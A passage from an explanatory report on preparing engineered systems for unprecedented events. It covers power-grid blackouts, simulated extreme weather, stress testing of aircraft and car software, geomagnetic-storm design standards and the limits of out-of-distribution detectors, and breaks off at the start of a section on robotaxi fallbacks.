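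In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Taleb describes events that lie outside anything past experience suggested, have extreme effects, and look explicable afterwards. He advises people to limit their exposure to such events instead of trying to predict them. His point about hindsight also applies to the investigators, who worked for almost a year, knew the outcome, and could discard every warning that led nowhere. Without a count of similar alarms that came to nothing, it is hard to say how worrying the January alarm should have been.

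In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), the Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell uses "perfect storm" for a rare combination of known factors and "black swan" for an event beyond existing knowledge. She argues that most disasters involve some of both, and that organisations too often use the labels to excuse a failure to prepare. Analysts can estimate the probability of a perfect storm from its parts and the dependencies between them, but they can only watch for early signals of a true black swan and respond quickly.

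ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the blackout a "perfect storm of multiple factors", as Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report in *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*. Factors can be much more likely to coincide when they depend on one another, so such an event may owe less to bad luck than the phrase suggests. Suppose a blackout needs four conditions, each present on 10 per cent of days. If they are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. If instead a mild, sunny day brings the first condition and gives each of the others an independent 50 per cent chance, they coincide on 1.25 per cent of days, more than four times a year. In Spain, sunshine, light line loading and a shortage of conventional plants tended to occur together, and the measures used to damp the oscillations raised the voltage further.

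Bialek's paper calls the interaction between oscillations and voltage "unexpected", but his lecture slides from two months earlier, Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, call it "overlooked" and stress that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. "Overlooked" is more accurate, because engineers knew that reconnecting lines raises the voltage and that fixed-power-factor plants absorb less reactive power when their output falls. The evidence therefore suggests that the mechanism could have been found in advance, as Paté-Cornell would argue, but that nobody could have stopped it once the disconnections began, as Perrow would argue.

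Preventing the cascade did not require predicting its exact sequence. According to Power Magazine, the experts' simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented it. Those reserves would also have helped against many other causes of high voltage. Taleb's advice and Paté-Cornell's both support investing in them, although an analyst still has to identify which reserve is short. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe, for example.

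Paté-Cornell's approach fits the first oscillation less well. The oscillation came from the electronic controls of a renewable plant, and Bialek says that engineers still do not understand how thousands of such controls behave when they share a grid. Similar oscillations appeared and vanished in northern Scotland in 2021 for no apparent reason. Engineers can't use a fault tree to assign a probability to a mechanism that nobody can yet describe, so for now the practical defence is to record such episodes and investigate them while they are still harmless. The ENTSO-E experts also recommended a routine check after every unexpected disconnection of a generator, including those that cause no trouble.

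## Constructing events that are missing from the record

STPA and the older methods describe scenarios in words. To find out how a drone or a power grid would behave in a scenario, engineers need data they can use in a simulation, such as hourly rainfall, lidar readings or the current in a transformer. Climate scientists, risk analysts and aviation engineers have each developed ways to construct such data for events that have never happened.

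### Many versions of the same years

In January 2014, about 205 millimetres of rain fell on south-east England, 30 per cent more than in any other January for over a century. In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (2017), Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues asked whether anyone could have anticipated it. Their method, UNSEEN, treats each year's weather as one sample of the weather possible in the climate of the time, and uses a climate model to generate more samples.

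The researchers started the model from observations of the atmosphere, oceans and sea ice on two dates in each of 35 years, and ran 40 versions from each date. Together, the runs produced 22,400 simulated winter months, compared with 210 real ones. Several of the simulated Januaries were wetter than January 2014.

The probability of a new record rises with the number of years and regions considered. In any given winter, south-east England has a 7 per cent chance that at least one month will break the rainfall record. At that rate, the chance of a new record within ten years is about 52 per cent. Across south-east England and three other regions, the chance that at least one breaks a record is 34 per cent each winter.

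The larger sample also narrows the range of estimates for extreme rainfall. With 35 years of data, an analyst could not rule out a 1 per cent annual chance of a month with 234 millimetres of rain. The estimate from the full set of simulations is about 0.05 per cent.

These figures are reliable only if the model simulates rainfall realistically. To test this, Thompson and colleagues drew series as long as the real record from the simulations and compared their average, spread and shape with those of the observed rainfall. They used only regions where the real values fell within the middle 95 per cent of the simulated ones. But a 35-year record contains few extremes, so a model that produced slightly too many or too few could still pass. All the simulated months also share the errors of one model, so the researchers warn that their results may be overconfident.

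The simulations also produced new combinations of familiar weather. Low pressure lay over the UK in the two wettest observed Januaries, but in some of the wettest simulated ones, moist air came north from the subtropics under a pressure pattern that does not normally bring wet weather there.

### Restarting a simulation before an extreme

Pooling takes a lot of computing for the rarest events, because a once-in-10,000-years heatwave appears on average once in 10,000 simulated years. Ensemble boosting concentrates the computing on times when an extreme is already close. Scientists pick the hottest heatwaves in an existing simulation and rerun the model from shortly before each one, with tiny changes to the starting conditions. Weather is chaotic, so the new runs diverge, and some become hotter than the original.

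*Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting* (2023) used this procedure to simulate a physically plausible Pacific Northwest heatwave hotter than the one observed. It also found that heatwaves much more intense than any on record are possible around Chicago and Paris. Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Unfathomable*, recommend such simulations for studies that need several variables to be physically consistent. An engineer testing a power grid can use the heat, humidity and wind from a single simulated event instead of combining record values that might never occur together.

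If the restart date is too late, the new runs have no time to diverge, and if it is too early, most of them no longer produce the heatwave. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2026) studies how to choose the date when the aim is to estimate the probabilities of extremes.

The reruns do not give those probabilities directly. If 5 out of 100 reruns exceed 45°C, the chance of such heat in an ordinary summer is not 5 per cent, because the scientists chose starting conditions that they knew had led to a heatwave. They would also need to know how often such conditions occur and how often they lead to a heatwave. Without that information, an engineer can test whether a machine survives the event but can't work out how much it is worth spending to make it survive.

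### Making a past event worse

A downward counterfactual is a version of a past event with a worse outcome. To construct one, the analyst starts with a real event, often a near miss, and lists the conditions that could easily have been different. The analyst then changes one for the worse, checks that the result is still possible, and repeats. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) proposes this method for hazards whose records are short compared with the return periods of the largest events. Woo notes that the scenarios analysts already invent to fill such gaps have worked poorly for many hazards.

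One example is the heavy rain in Cumbria, in north-west England, on 20 November 2009. An analyst who asked how it could have been heavier might have considered a very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather in much of the world. One occurred in 2015, and northern England had its wettest December on record that year. However, this example relies on hindsight, and it does not show that El Niño caused the 2015 rain or that an analyst in 2009 would have picked it from dozens of other possibilities.

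A solar storm in 2012 was a clearer near miss. On 23 July an exceptionally fast coronal mass ejection crossed the Earth's orbit and hit a NASA spacecraft. It would probably have hit the Earth if it had left the Sun about a week earlier, so an analyst can construct the missing event by changing only the date of the eruption.

*Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* extends the method to combinations of natural hazards and human factors, for which no databases exist. An analyst could use it to build the robotaxi chain described earlier, starting with the San Francisco blackout, then adding the flat batteries in the phone masts and then the satellite errors. Each change is modest, but a fallback that copes with one may fail when a second is added.

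This gives engineers a sequence to test, but not the probability that it will occur. The search also tends to stay close to events people remember, so it is better at finding new combinations than new mechanisms.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing automates the search for a bad sequence. A program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of pedestrians, and learns by trial and error which of them lead to failure. After each disturbance *x*ₜ, it receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. If the run ends without a failure, it also receives a penalty *d* for the distance by which the failure was missed, such as the gap between two aircraft. Its total score is

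Σ log P(*x*ₜ) − *d*

where *d* is zero if the failure occurs. The penalty steers the program toward failure, and the logarithms steer it toward likely ones. Suppose one violent gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would cause a crash, and so would three mild disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The gust scores −9.2 and the three mild disturbances score −6.9, so the program prefers the combination, which is ten times as likely.

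*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of impending collisions. The researchers found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the system's developers. They also compared ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS, and the results contributed to ACAS X's certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adapted the method to the software that predicts an airliner's path. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, found more likely failures than an older search method and did so more efficiently. The study's sensor and pedestrian models still needed to be more realistic.

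The program's ranking depends on the probabilities that engineers give it. If they treat five sensor errors as independent, it will almost never choose all five together, even if a single solar storm could cause them all.

### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

Finding a likely path to failure does not give the total probability of failure. Importance sampling can estimate it from a simulator in which rare conditions are deliberately common. Let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of a set of conditions *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability with which the simulator draws it. After *n* runs, the estimated probability of failure is

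(1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in failure and 0 otherwise. If the simulator draws a set of conditions 1,000 times too often, a failure under those conditions counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose strong gusts, a weak battery and a lost satellite signal each affect 1 drone flight in 100, independently of each other. The drone crashes only if all three occur together, which happens on one flight in a million, but the engineer does not know this. Ordinary simulation would need a million runs to produce one crash on average. The engineer instead gives each condition a probability of one half, so all three occur in about one run in eight. Each crash then has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008. If 520 of 4,000 runs end in a crash, the estimate is

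520 × 0.000008/4,000 = 1.04 × 10⁻⁶

The standard error is about 4 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500 million runs to be as precise.

The estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose that on a flight with strong gusts, each of the other two conditions has an independent 50 per cent chance of occurring. All three then occur on 2,500 flights in a million. The simulator would produce the same 520 crashes, because only the weights depend on the real probabilities.

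The engineer could also miss another cause of crashes. Suppose a fourth condition, which affects one flight in 100,000, brings the drone down by itself, and the simulator draws it only at that natural rate. The true crash rate is then about 11 in a million, but the fourth condition has a 96 per cent chance of never appearing in 4,000 runs. If it doesn't appear, the engineer will again estimate about one in a million, with a standard error of around 4 per cent.

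### Faster tests of automated cars

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to driving. In the simulator, a neural network controls the surrounding cars and occasionally makes one of them do something dangerous. The researchers trained the network on driving data with the uneventful parts removed. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, this leaves the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light.

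Feng and colleagues report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speedup applied to testing for deaths, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The team also tested a real car on highway and urban tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with virtual traffic.

The figures come from the method's developers. The method needs realistic probabilities for what other drivers do, and these come from data on ordinary traffic. It can therefore measure a car's crash rate in such traffic much faster than road testing can, but it can't give the rate for a city without working traffic lights unless it has data on how people drive there.

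### Waymo's generated streets

Generative AI can produce scenes for which a company has no recordings. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo says the simulator can show situations its cars have never encountered because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a fire, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

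According to Waymo, the simulator generates lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a typed instruction, rearrange traffic and signals, or replay a real drive with the car making a different decision. The simulator can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

In its post, Waymo supports its claims with demonstrations but doesn't report how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar or how often the car handled the scenes safely. Outside researchers could check both with rare events that Waymo's cars have recorded. They would keep these recordings out of the model's training data, generate the same events, and compare the car's behaviour in the two versions. This check matters because a video of a flood shows what the water looks like, but not necessarily how deep it is or how it affects the brakes.

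A solar storm would be almost invisible in such a simulator, because cameras and lidar barely register it. Engineers could switch off every traffic light in a scene, but they would have to separately add the satellite errors, the failing mobile network and the queue for remote help.

### The design storm for North American grids

For the North American grid, NERC, the organisation that writes the grid's reliability standards, sets the design event for solar storms in a standard called TPL-007. NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, the fourth version, defines the peak electric field in the ground as

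*E* = 8 × α × β volts per kilometre

The 8 is an estimate, in volts per kilometre, of the field in a once-in-100-years storm at a geomagnetic latitude of 60 degrees, over ground like Quebec's. The factor α adjusts for latitude and falls from 1 at 60 degrees to 0.1 at 40. β adjusts for how well the local ground conducts electricity and ranges from 0.21 to 1.17. At 52 degrees α is about 0.4, so over ground with a β of 0.81 the design field is about 2.6 volts per kilometre.

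Engineers also need to know how the electric field varies during the storm. NERC scaled up magnetic measurements recorded in Ottawa during the March 1989 storm until the calculated field peaked at 8 volts per kilometre. The design event is therefore an enlarged version of that storm, but a larger storm might develop differently.

Planners have to simulate their grid in this event at least once every five years. Some customers may lose power, but the voltage must not collapse and failures must not cascade. Besides the strength of the storm, the standard includes a known causal chain. Planners must assume that protection systems disconnect equipment that supports the voltage, as they did in Quebec in 1989.

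### Criticism and revision of the standard

In *Review of the GMD Benchmark Event in TPL-007-1*, Backhaus and Rivera (2015), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argued that NERC's benchmark of 8 volts per kilometre was too low. NERC had treated magnetic readings taken ten seconds apart as independent events. A single surge lasts longer than that, so NERC included many weaker readings from each surge, which made the highest fields appear rarer than they were. Backhaus and Rivera counted only the peak of each surge and fitted a power law to the largest values. Their once-in-100-years estimates for eight European measuring stations ranged from 8.4 to 16.6 volts per kilometre and averaged 13.2.

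They also questioned the latitude factor, which was based mostly on weaker storms. In the strongest storms they studied, a second peak in magnetic activity appeared at about 52 degrees, near the latitude of New York City, where the standard sharply reduces the field. But the evidence for this peak is limited because each of their two most extreme categories contained only one storm.

The US energy regulator, FERC, approved the standard in September 2016 but ordered changes to the benchmark's definition, according to NERC's development history. NERC's *Supplemental GMD Event Description* (2017) explains that the benchmark is an average over a wide area, which smooths out local peaks. NERC therefore added a second design event, with a field of 12 volts per kilometre over an area about 100 kilometres from north to south.

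| Estimate | Peak field (volts per kilometre) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| NERC benchmark | 8 | Average over a wide area |
| NERC supplemental event | 12 | A local peak |
| Backhaus and Rivera | 13.2 (8.4 to 16.6) | Individual measuring stations |
| British worst case | Above 20 | Peak in Britain |

The first three rows assume ground like Quebec's. Backhaus and Rivera used individual stations, so their average is more comparable to the supplemental event than to the benchmark, and it differs only slightly from the supplemental event. The fourth version of the standard, which FERC approved in March 2020, requires corrective plans if a grid fails in either event. This version keeps the original value of 8 and the latitude formula. PolicyRisk's *Power Grid Braces for Solar Storms in Routine Data Extension* (2026), which summarises a FERC notice from May 2026, still refers to it.

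Ground models are another source of error. Love (2016) noted in *Geoelectric hazard maps for the continental United States* that NERC's preliminary benchmarks relied on simple models of the ground "of undetermined accuracy". The standard now lets planners use their own ground models instead if they can justify them. Lucas, Love and colleagues (2020) calculated in *A 100-year geoelectric hazard analysis for the U.S. high-voltage power grid* that a once-in-100-years storm could induce more than 1,000 volts along some American lines.

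New Zealand's grid owner, Transpower, chose a much stronger design storm, in which the magnetic field changes by 4,000 nanotesla in a minute. Girgis (2026), in an evaluation by the transformer maker Hitachi Energy, puts this at about four times the intensity of NERC's benchmark. In 27 of the 119 transformers or groups of transformers studied, the calculated temperature of structural parts exceeded the 200°C limit, though in 13 of those the excess was too small and brief to do significant damage. Two were at risk of catastrophic failure and would need either a device to block the current or disconnection before the storm. Hitachi Energy has a commercial interest in such findings, but they also depend on the choice of storm. A storm a quarter as strong would drive roughly a quarter of the current, and the study might have found far fewer problems.

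### Finding what a simulator leaves out

A simulator includes only the mechanisms that people programmed into it or that it learned from data. The climate model in the UNSEEN study can't fully represent the heavy rain that forms over hills, and running it another thousand times wouldn't fix this. Backhaus and Rivera likewise had to assume that larger storms follow the same physics as smaller ones, but noted that differences between their stations might mean this assumption is wrong.

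Field exercises can reveal mechanisms in real equipment that nobody has documented. Engineers record the simulator's predictions, then disturb the real system under safe conditions and compare the results. Suppose a mobile operator disconnects the satellite antennas at 20 masts. The simulator predicts that the masts' clocks will stay accurate for 42 hours, but one mast loses synchronisation after 25 minutes. An engineer finds that a contractor fitted a cheaper clock there. The company can then inspect its other masts, correct the simulator and rerun every scenario that depends on timing.

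Small natural events can serve the same purpose. Girgis reports that a transformer in Dunedin, New Zealand, failed during a weak geomagnetic storm in 2001, which prompted Transpower to reassess the hazard. Scientists have since checked their model of storm currents against 20 years of measurements from 99 transformers. TPL-007 also requires North American planners to collect data on storm currents and the magnetic field. But the storm of May 2024 was only about a tenth as strong as New Zealand's design storm, so agreement with past measurements can't rule out a mechanism that appears only at higher currents.

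Engineers can't produce a geomagnetic storm, so they imitate its effects, and they may leave one out. But an exercise can still reveal unexpected consequences of the effects they include. For example, an operator would have to cut mains power and satellite signals at the same time to find a backup that fails only when both are missing.

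## Detecting an unfamiliar situation during operation

Simulations and exercises prepare a machine only for events that someone has thought to construct. For anything else, the machine or its operator has to notice during operation that the situation is unfamiliar. A detector usually gives each input a novelty score, which should be higher for inputs unlike the training data, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers normally set the threshold using only familiar data, for example so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass.

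### Scores from a single network

An image classifier computes a number called a logit for each class it knows. The softmax function turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest detector looks at the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability,

max e^(*fᵢ*) / Σ e^(*fⱼ*)

and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that this works surprisingly well. With a classifier of small photos, a familiar image had a higher maximum than a novel one 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The method was weaker when the novelty was subtle. For a program that labels parts of speech and had learned from newspaper text, the figure was 80 per cent for tweets but only 61 for blogs, which read more like a newspaper.

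However, the maximum softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the maximum averaged 91 per cent. Softmax uses only the differences between logits and discards their overall level, so logits of 10, 5 and 0 give the same maximum, 99.3 per cent, as logits of 5, 0 and −5.

The energy score keeps the overall level:

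*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ e^(*fᵢ*/*T*)

where *T* is a scaling constant. With *T* = 1, the two sets of logits have energies of about −10 and −5, and the higher energy indicates novelty. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real case in which a familiar and a novel image had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They argue that energy reflects how common an input is. But ordinary training does not enforce this, because adding the same number to all the logits for an image changes its energy without changing the probabilities or the training error.

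The Mahalanobis distance uses a network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. If **z** is the list of features for a new input, and **μ** and **Σ** are the mean and covariance of the features in familiar data, the distance is

*D* = √((**z** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average, allowing for how the features normally vary together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An input of (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, but an input of (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. The distance can therefore detect some new combinations of familiar values. It misses novelty that leaves the features unchanged, and it relies on familiar data forming an elliptical cloud, or one such cloud per class. It also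 needs a lot of data, because the covariance matrix of 1,000 features has 500,500 separate values to estimate.

Liu and colleagues compared these scores using thresholds that passed 95 per cent of familiar images. The table shows the share of novel images each score missed, averaged across six collections.

| Score | Missed by a 10-class network | Missed by a 100-class network |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 51% | 80% |
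| Energy | 33% | 74% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37% | 54% |
| Energy, after training on examples of novelty | 3% | 48% |

No score that used the original network was best in both cases. The extra training in the last row used a large collection of miscellaneous images as examples of unfamiliar input. It helped greatly with the 10-class network, but developers can't collect examples of an event that has never happened.

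### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several models and measure how much their outputs differ, for example by the variance

(1/*M*) Σ (*fₘ*(*x*) − *f̄*(*x*))²

where *M* is the number of models and *f̄*(*x*) is their average output. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and may diverge elsewhere. In the earlier example of a machine with no record of a storm and an outage together, the three models predicted failure rates of 9, 25 and 100 per cent. Their disagreement would have been a clear warning. Five additive models would all have predicted 9 per cent, with no sign of trouble.

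Models in an ensemble can make the same mistake if they share a design and training data, as the AI weather models did on record-breaking days. Running several large networks also takes more computing power. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, but suitable for verification and for systems with less demanding safety requirements.

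### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Engineers score *n* familiar inputs not used in training and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, they use the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 inputs and α at 5 per cent, this is the 95th score. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the top five.

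The argument holds for any score, even a crude one, but it requires the new input and the earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. An unprecedented event breaks this assumption. In a citywide power cut, thousands of harmless street scenes may look darker than anything in the calibration data, so the false-alarm rate could rise far above 5 per cent just when staff are busiest. The method's guarantee also covers only familiar inputs, so a novel one may go undetected.

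Guaranteeing a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of calibration data. For a rate of at most one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 calibration scores.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one decision in a million is truly novel. A detector catches 95 per cent of novel cases and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of familiar ones. If π is the share of novel cases, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

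π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

In a million decisions, the detector raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 10,500 is real. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that the usual measure of a detector, the chance that it rates a novel input as less familiar than a familiar one, is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other.

If a robotaxi made one such decision every second, it would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. If it stopped each time, it would be useless as a taxi and a hazard to the traffic behind it. If it called for help instead, and each call took 30 seconds, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 900 people answering calls at any given time, about 13 times as many as Waymo had on duty for a fleet of that size. People who get 10,000 false alarms for every real one are also likely to start dismissing alarms without checking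 them. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it.

Raising a novelty detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more novel cases. If the scores of familiar and novel cases follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to one in a million lowers the detection rate from 95 to about 22 per cent. Even then, if one case in a million is novel, fewer than one alarm in five is correct.

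An odd reflection that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well, so waiting for three alarms in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if alarms were independent. With independent alarms, waiting would cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million and still catch 86 per cent of novel situations that last long enough.

### When detection cannot be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that an algorithm cannot learn to detect novelty from familiar data alone if any combination of familiar and novel data may occur. Learning here means that the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every combination under consideration.

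The difficulty arises when familiar and novel inputs overlap. Let α now be the share of novel inputs during operation, *R*_in the error on familiar inputs and *R*_out the error on novel ones. When α is unknown, learning requires

min [(1 − α)*R*_in + α*R*_out] = (1 − α) min *R*_in + α min *R*_out

where each minimum is over the available detectors. Suppose a ship and a solar storm can produce the same magnetic signal. A detector that accepts every signal makes no errors on ships, and one that rejects every signal makes no errors on storms, so the right side is zero. No single detector can do both, so the left side is greater than zero. The best compromise depends on how common storms are, and a record of ships contains no information about that.

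Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and nobody can tell from the examples whether a gap contains novel inputs or familiar ones that have yet to appear. Detection can be learned in some narrower settings, such as when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. In a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar limits for a performance measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not remove the problem.

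*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result but also finds more cases in which detection is possible. In one such case, every novel input lies at least a known distance from all familiar ones. A detector can then flag any input that is at least that far from every training example. It will never miss a novel input, and its false alarms will become rarer as training examples accumulate.

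The number of examples needed can be enormous, though. Dividing each of ten measurements into ten intervals creates 10 billion cells to cover. The distance condition also fails when a novel input looks the same as a familiar one, as happened with the sea mines. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the usual tests have favourable properties, but an unprecedented event may lack those properties.

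### Detectors as safety evidence

No detector works in every situation, but a detector can still support a safety case. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable requirement for it, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Before release, developers can use detectors to find gaps in the training data and regions where the model performs badly. During operation, alarms can trigger a fallback, and a lasting change in the detector's scores can prompt developers to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

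A detection rate measures performance only on the kinds of novelty that were tested. Hodge and colleagues note that results depend heavily on which novel examples the testers choose. If the 95 per cent rate in the base-rate example came from tests on unfamiliar road signs, it would be weak evidence that the system would detect a solar storm.

They also criticise researchers who treat "novel" as if it meant "unsafe". A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should still be able to avoid obstacles under a black one, but a detector may flag the ceiling. It is worse for a detector to accept an input that looks familiar but can still lead to a dangerous decision. Hodge and colleagues favour detectors that concentrate on features relevant to the task, though designers must then know which features those are. A detector must also be fast enough to be useful, but very few of the papers they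 reviewed report running times.

### Consistency between sensors

Sensors that measure the same thing can check each other without a model of what is familiar. Suppose a car estimates its position from satellites with a standard error of 4 metres and from a map with a standard error of 3 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres. An alarm set at three times this value, or 15 metres, will rarely sound by chance, but it will also miss most satellite errors of 8 metres.

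A satellite navigation receiver can run a similar check on the signals it receives. It needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth lets it test whether the signals agree. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and usually find the faulty one, because the remaining five signals agree only when the faulty one is excluded. Engineers call this method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

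The check works best when one satellite is wrong and the others are right. In a geomagnetic storm, many signals can be wrong together. Suppose the error in the distance to satellite *i* is

*eᵢ* = *a* + *k* × *sᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is 1 for a satellite on the southern horizon, 0 for one overhead and −1 for one on the northern horizon. The receiver will treat *a* as a clock error and place itself *k* metres too far north, and all the signals will agree perfectly. Real delays would not follow this pattern exactly, so the check might catch part of the error. Comparing the result with motion sensors is safer, provided that they have not just reset their position to match the satellites, as the drone's backup did in the earlier example.

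### A world model on an inspection robot

A world model is a network that predicts what a machine's sensors will register next. If its prediction is badly wrong, the scene is probably unlike its training data. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used these prediction errors to monitor a robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites, in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. They trained one model on videos of successful readings and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. A video that fits only the first model counts as a success, one that fits only the second as a known failure, and one that fits neither as an anomaly. The anomalies in the test included glare, shadows and blur.

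The best-balanced method correctly identified about 91 per cent of anomalies (48 of 53), known failures (34 of 37) and successes (41 of 45) when its thresholds were set at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. At the 95th percentile, it identified only 77 per cent of anomalies and 76 per cent of successes, and at the highest calibration score it identified no anomalies. Raising the thresholds lets each model accept more videos of the wrong kind, which makes even successes harder to tell from failures.

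These are good results for a small dataset, but 91 per cent is probably somewhat optimistic because it was the best balance among seven scores and three thresholds tried on the same test videos. Mahalanobis distance caught every anomaly, but Ho and colleagues trusted it less because it tended to overfit the calibration data. They also acknowledge that they could not assume exchangeability, so their thresholds have no conformal guarantee.

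At the 95th percentile, the preferred method gave its warning, on average, about two to three and a half seconds before a human observer noticed the outcome. In a live trial, however, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the robot sent its data to outside computers. The delay was acceptable because the robot could zoom in and try again when an image was blurred. A car in traffic would need a much faster answer and far fewer false alarms.

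### Language models as monitors

A scene can be unusual in its meaning even when every object in it is familiar. For example, a car's software may correctly recognise a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights to a building site, but wrongly treat the lights as instructions. A monitor could describe the scene in words and prompt a language model to identify anything that might mislead the car. Ho and colleagues cite two studies of this approach, Elhafsi et al. (2023) and Sinha et al. (2024), as examples of models that use the meaning of a scene as well as its visual patterns.

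Hodge and colleagues describe AESOP, a system by Sinha and colleagues that first compares the current situation with past experience and then uses a language model to help choose a fallback. A later system, FORTRESS, generates fallbacks during operation using models that handle both images and text.

A second stage of review can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews the alarms in the base-rate example, dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones and confirms 90 per cent of the real ones. About one confirmed alarm in 118 would then be real, compared with one alarm in 10,500 before. This assumes that the inputs that cause errors in the first detector do not also cause errors in the language model.

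Tests of such monitors can be misleading. Hodge and colleagues report that CLIP, a model that links images and text, detected subtly novel images with over 90 per cent accuracy when researchers gave it the names of the novel classes. In an unprecedented event, nobody would have those names. A model trained on much of the internet may also have learned from the supposedly novel test images.

### Novelty across a fleet

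A monitor on one car compares that car's inputs with past inputs, so it can't detect an event that is unusual only because it affects many cars at once. In the San Francisco blackout, a dark traffic light could have been a familiar situation to any one car. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally spends one minute in 10,000 at a dark light, so that on average 0.1 cars are at one in any given minute. If the cars encountered dark lights independently, five or more would be at one in the same minute about once in 25 years. A central monitor could therefore raise an alarm after a handful of simultaneous reports, even while every car's own novelty score remained normal.

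Small errors can reveal a pattern in the same way. Suppose satellite positions differ from map positions by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 metres in each direction. An 8-metre error to the north is unremarkable for one car. If 1,000 cars had independent errors, their average would have a standard error of 5/√1,000, or 0.16 metres, so an average error of 8 metres to the north would be overwhelming evidence of a shared cause. The mine explosions off Hon La were also evidence of a shared cause, since ships were very unlikely to have set off 20 mines within 30 seconds.

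Real cars are not independent even on ordinary days, because one local power cut can darken several junctions and cars in the same city share some satellite error. Engineers therefore have to set fleet thresholds from records of the whole fleet. The central monitor also needs the mobile network, which the same event may interrupt. Losing contact with many cars at once would warn the operator that something was wrong, but each car would then have to respond without help.

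## What an autonomous system does when it cannot decide

When a machine detects an unfamiliar situation or loses contact with its operator, it can stop, hand control to simpler software, carry on with fewer functions or ask a person for help. Each fallback depends on certain conditions, and the event that causes the machine's normal software to fail can also remove those conditions. This happened to San Francisco's robotaxis twice in seven months.

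### What each fallback needs

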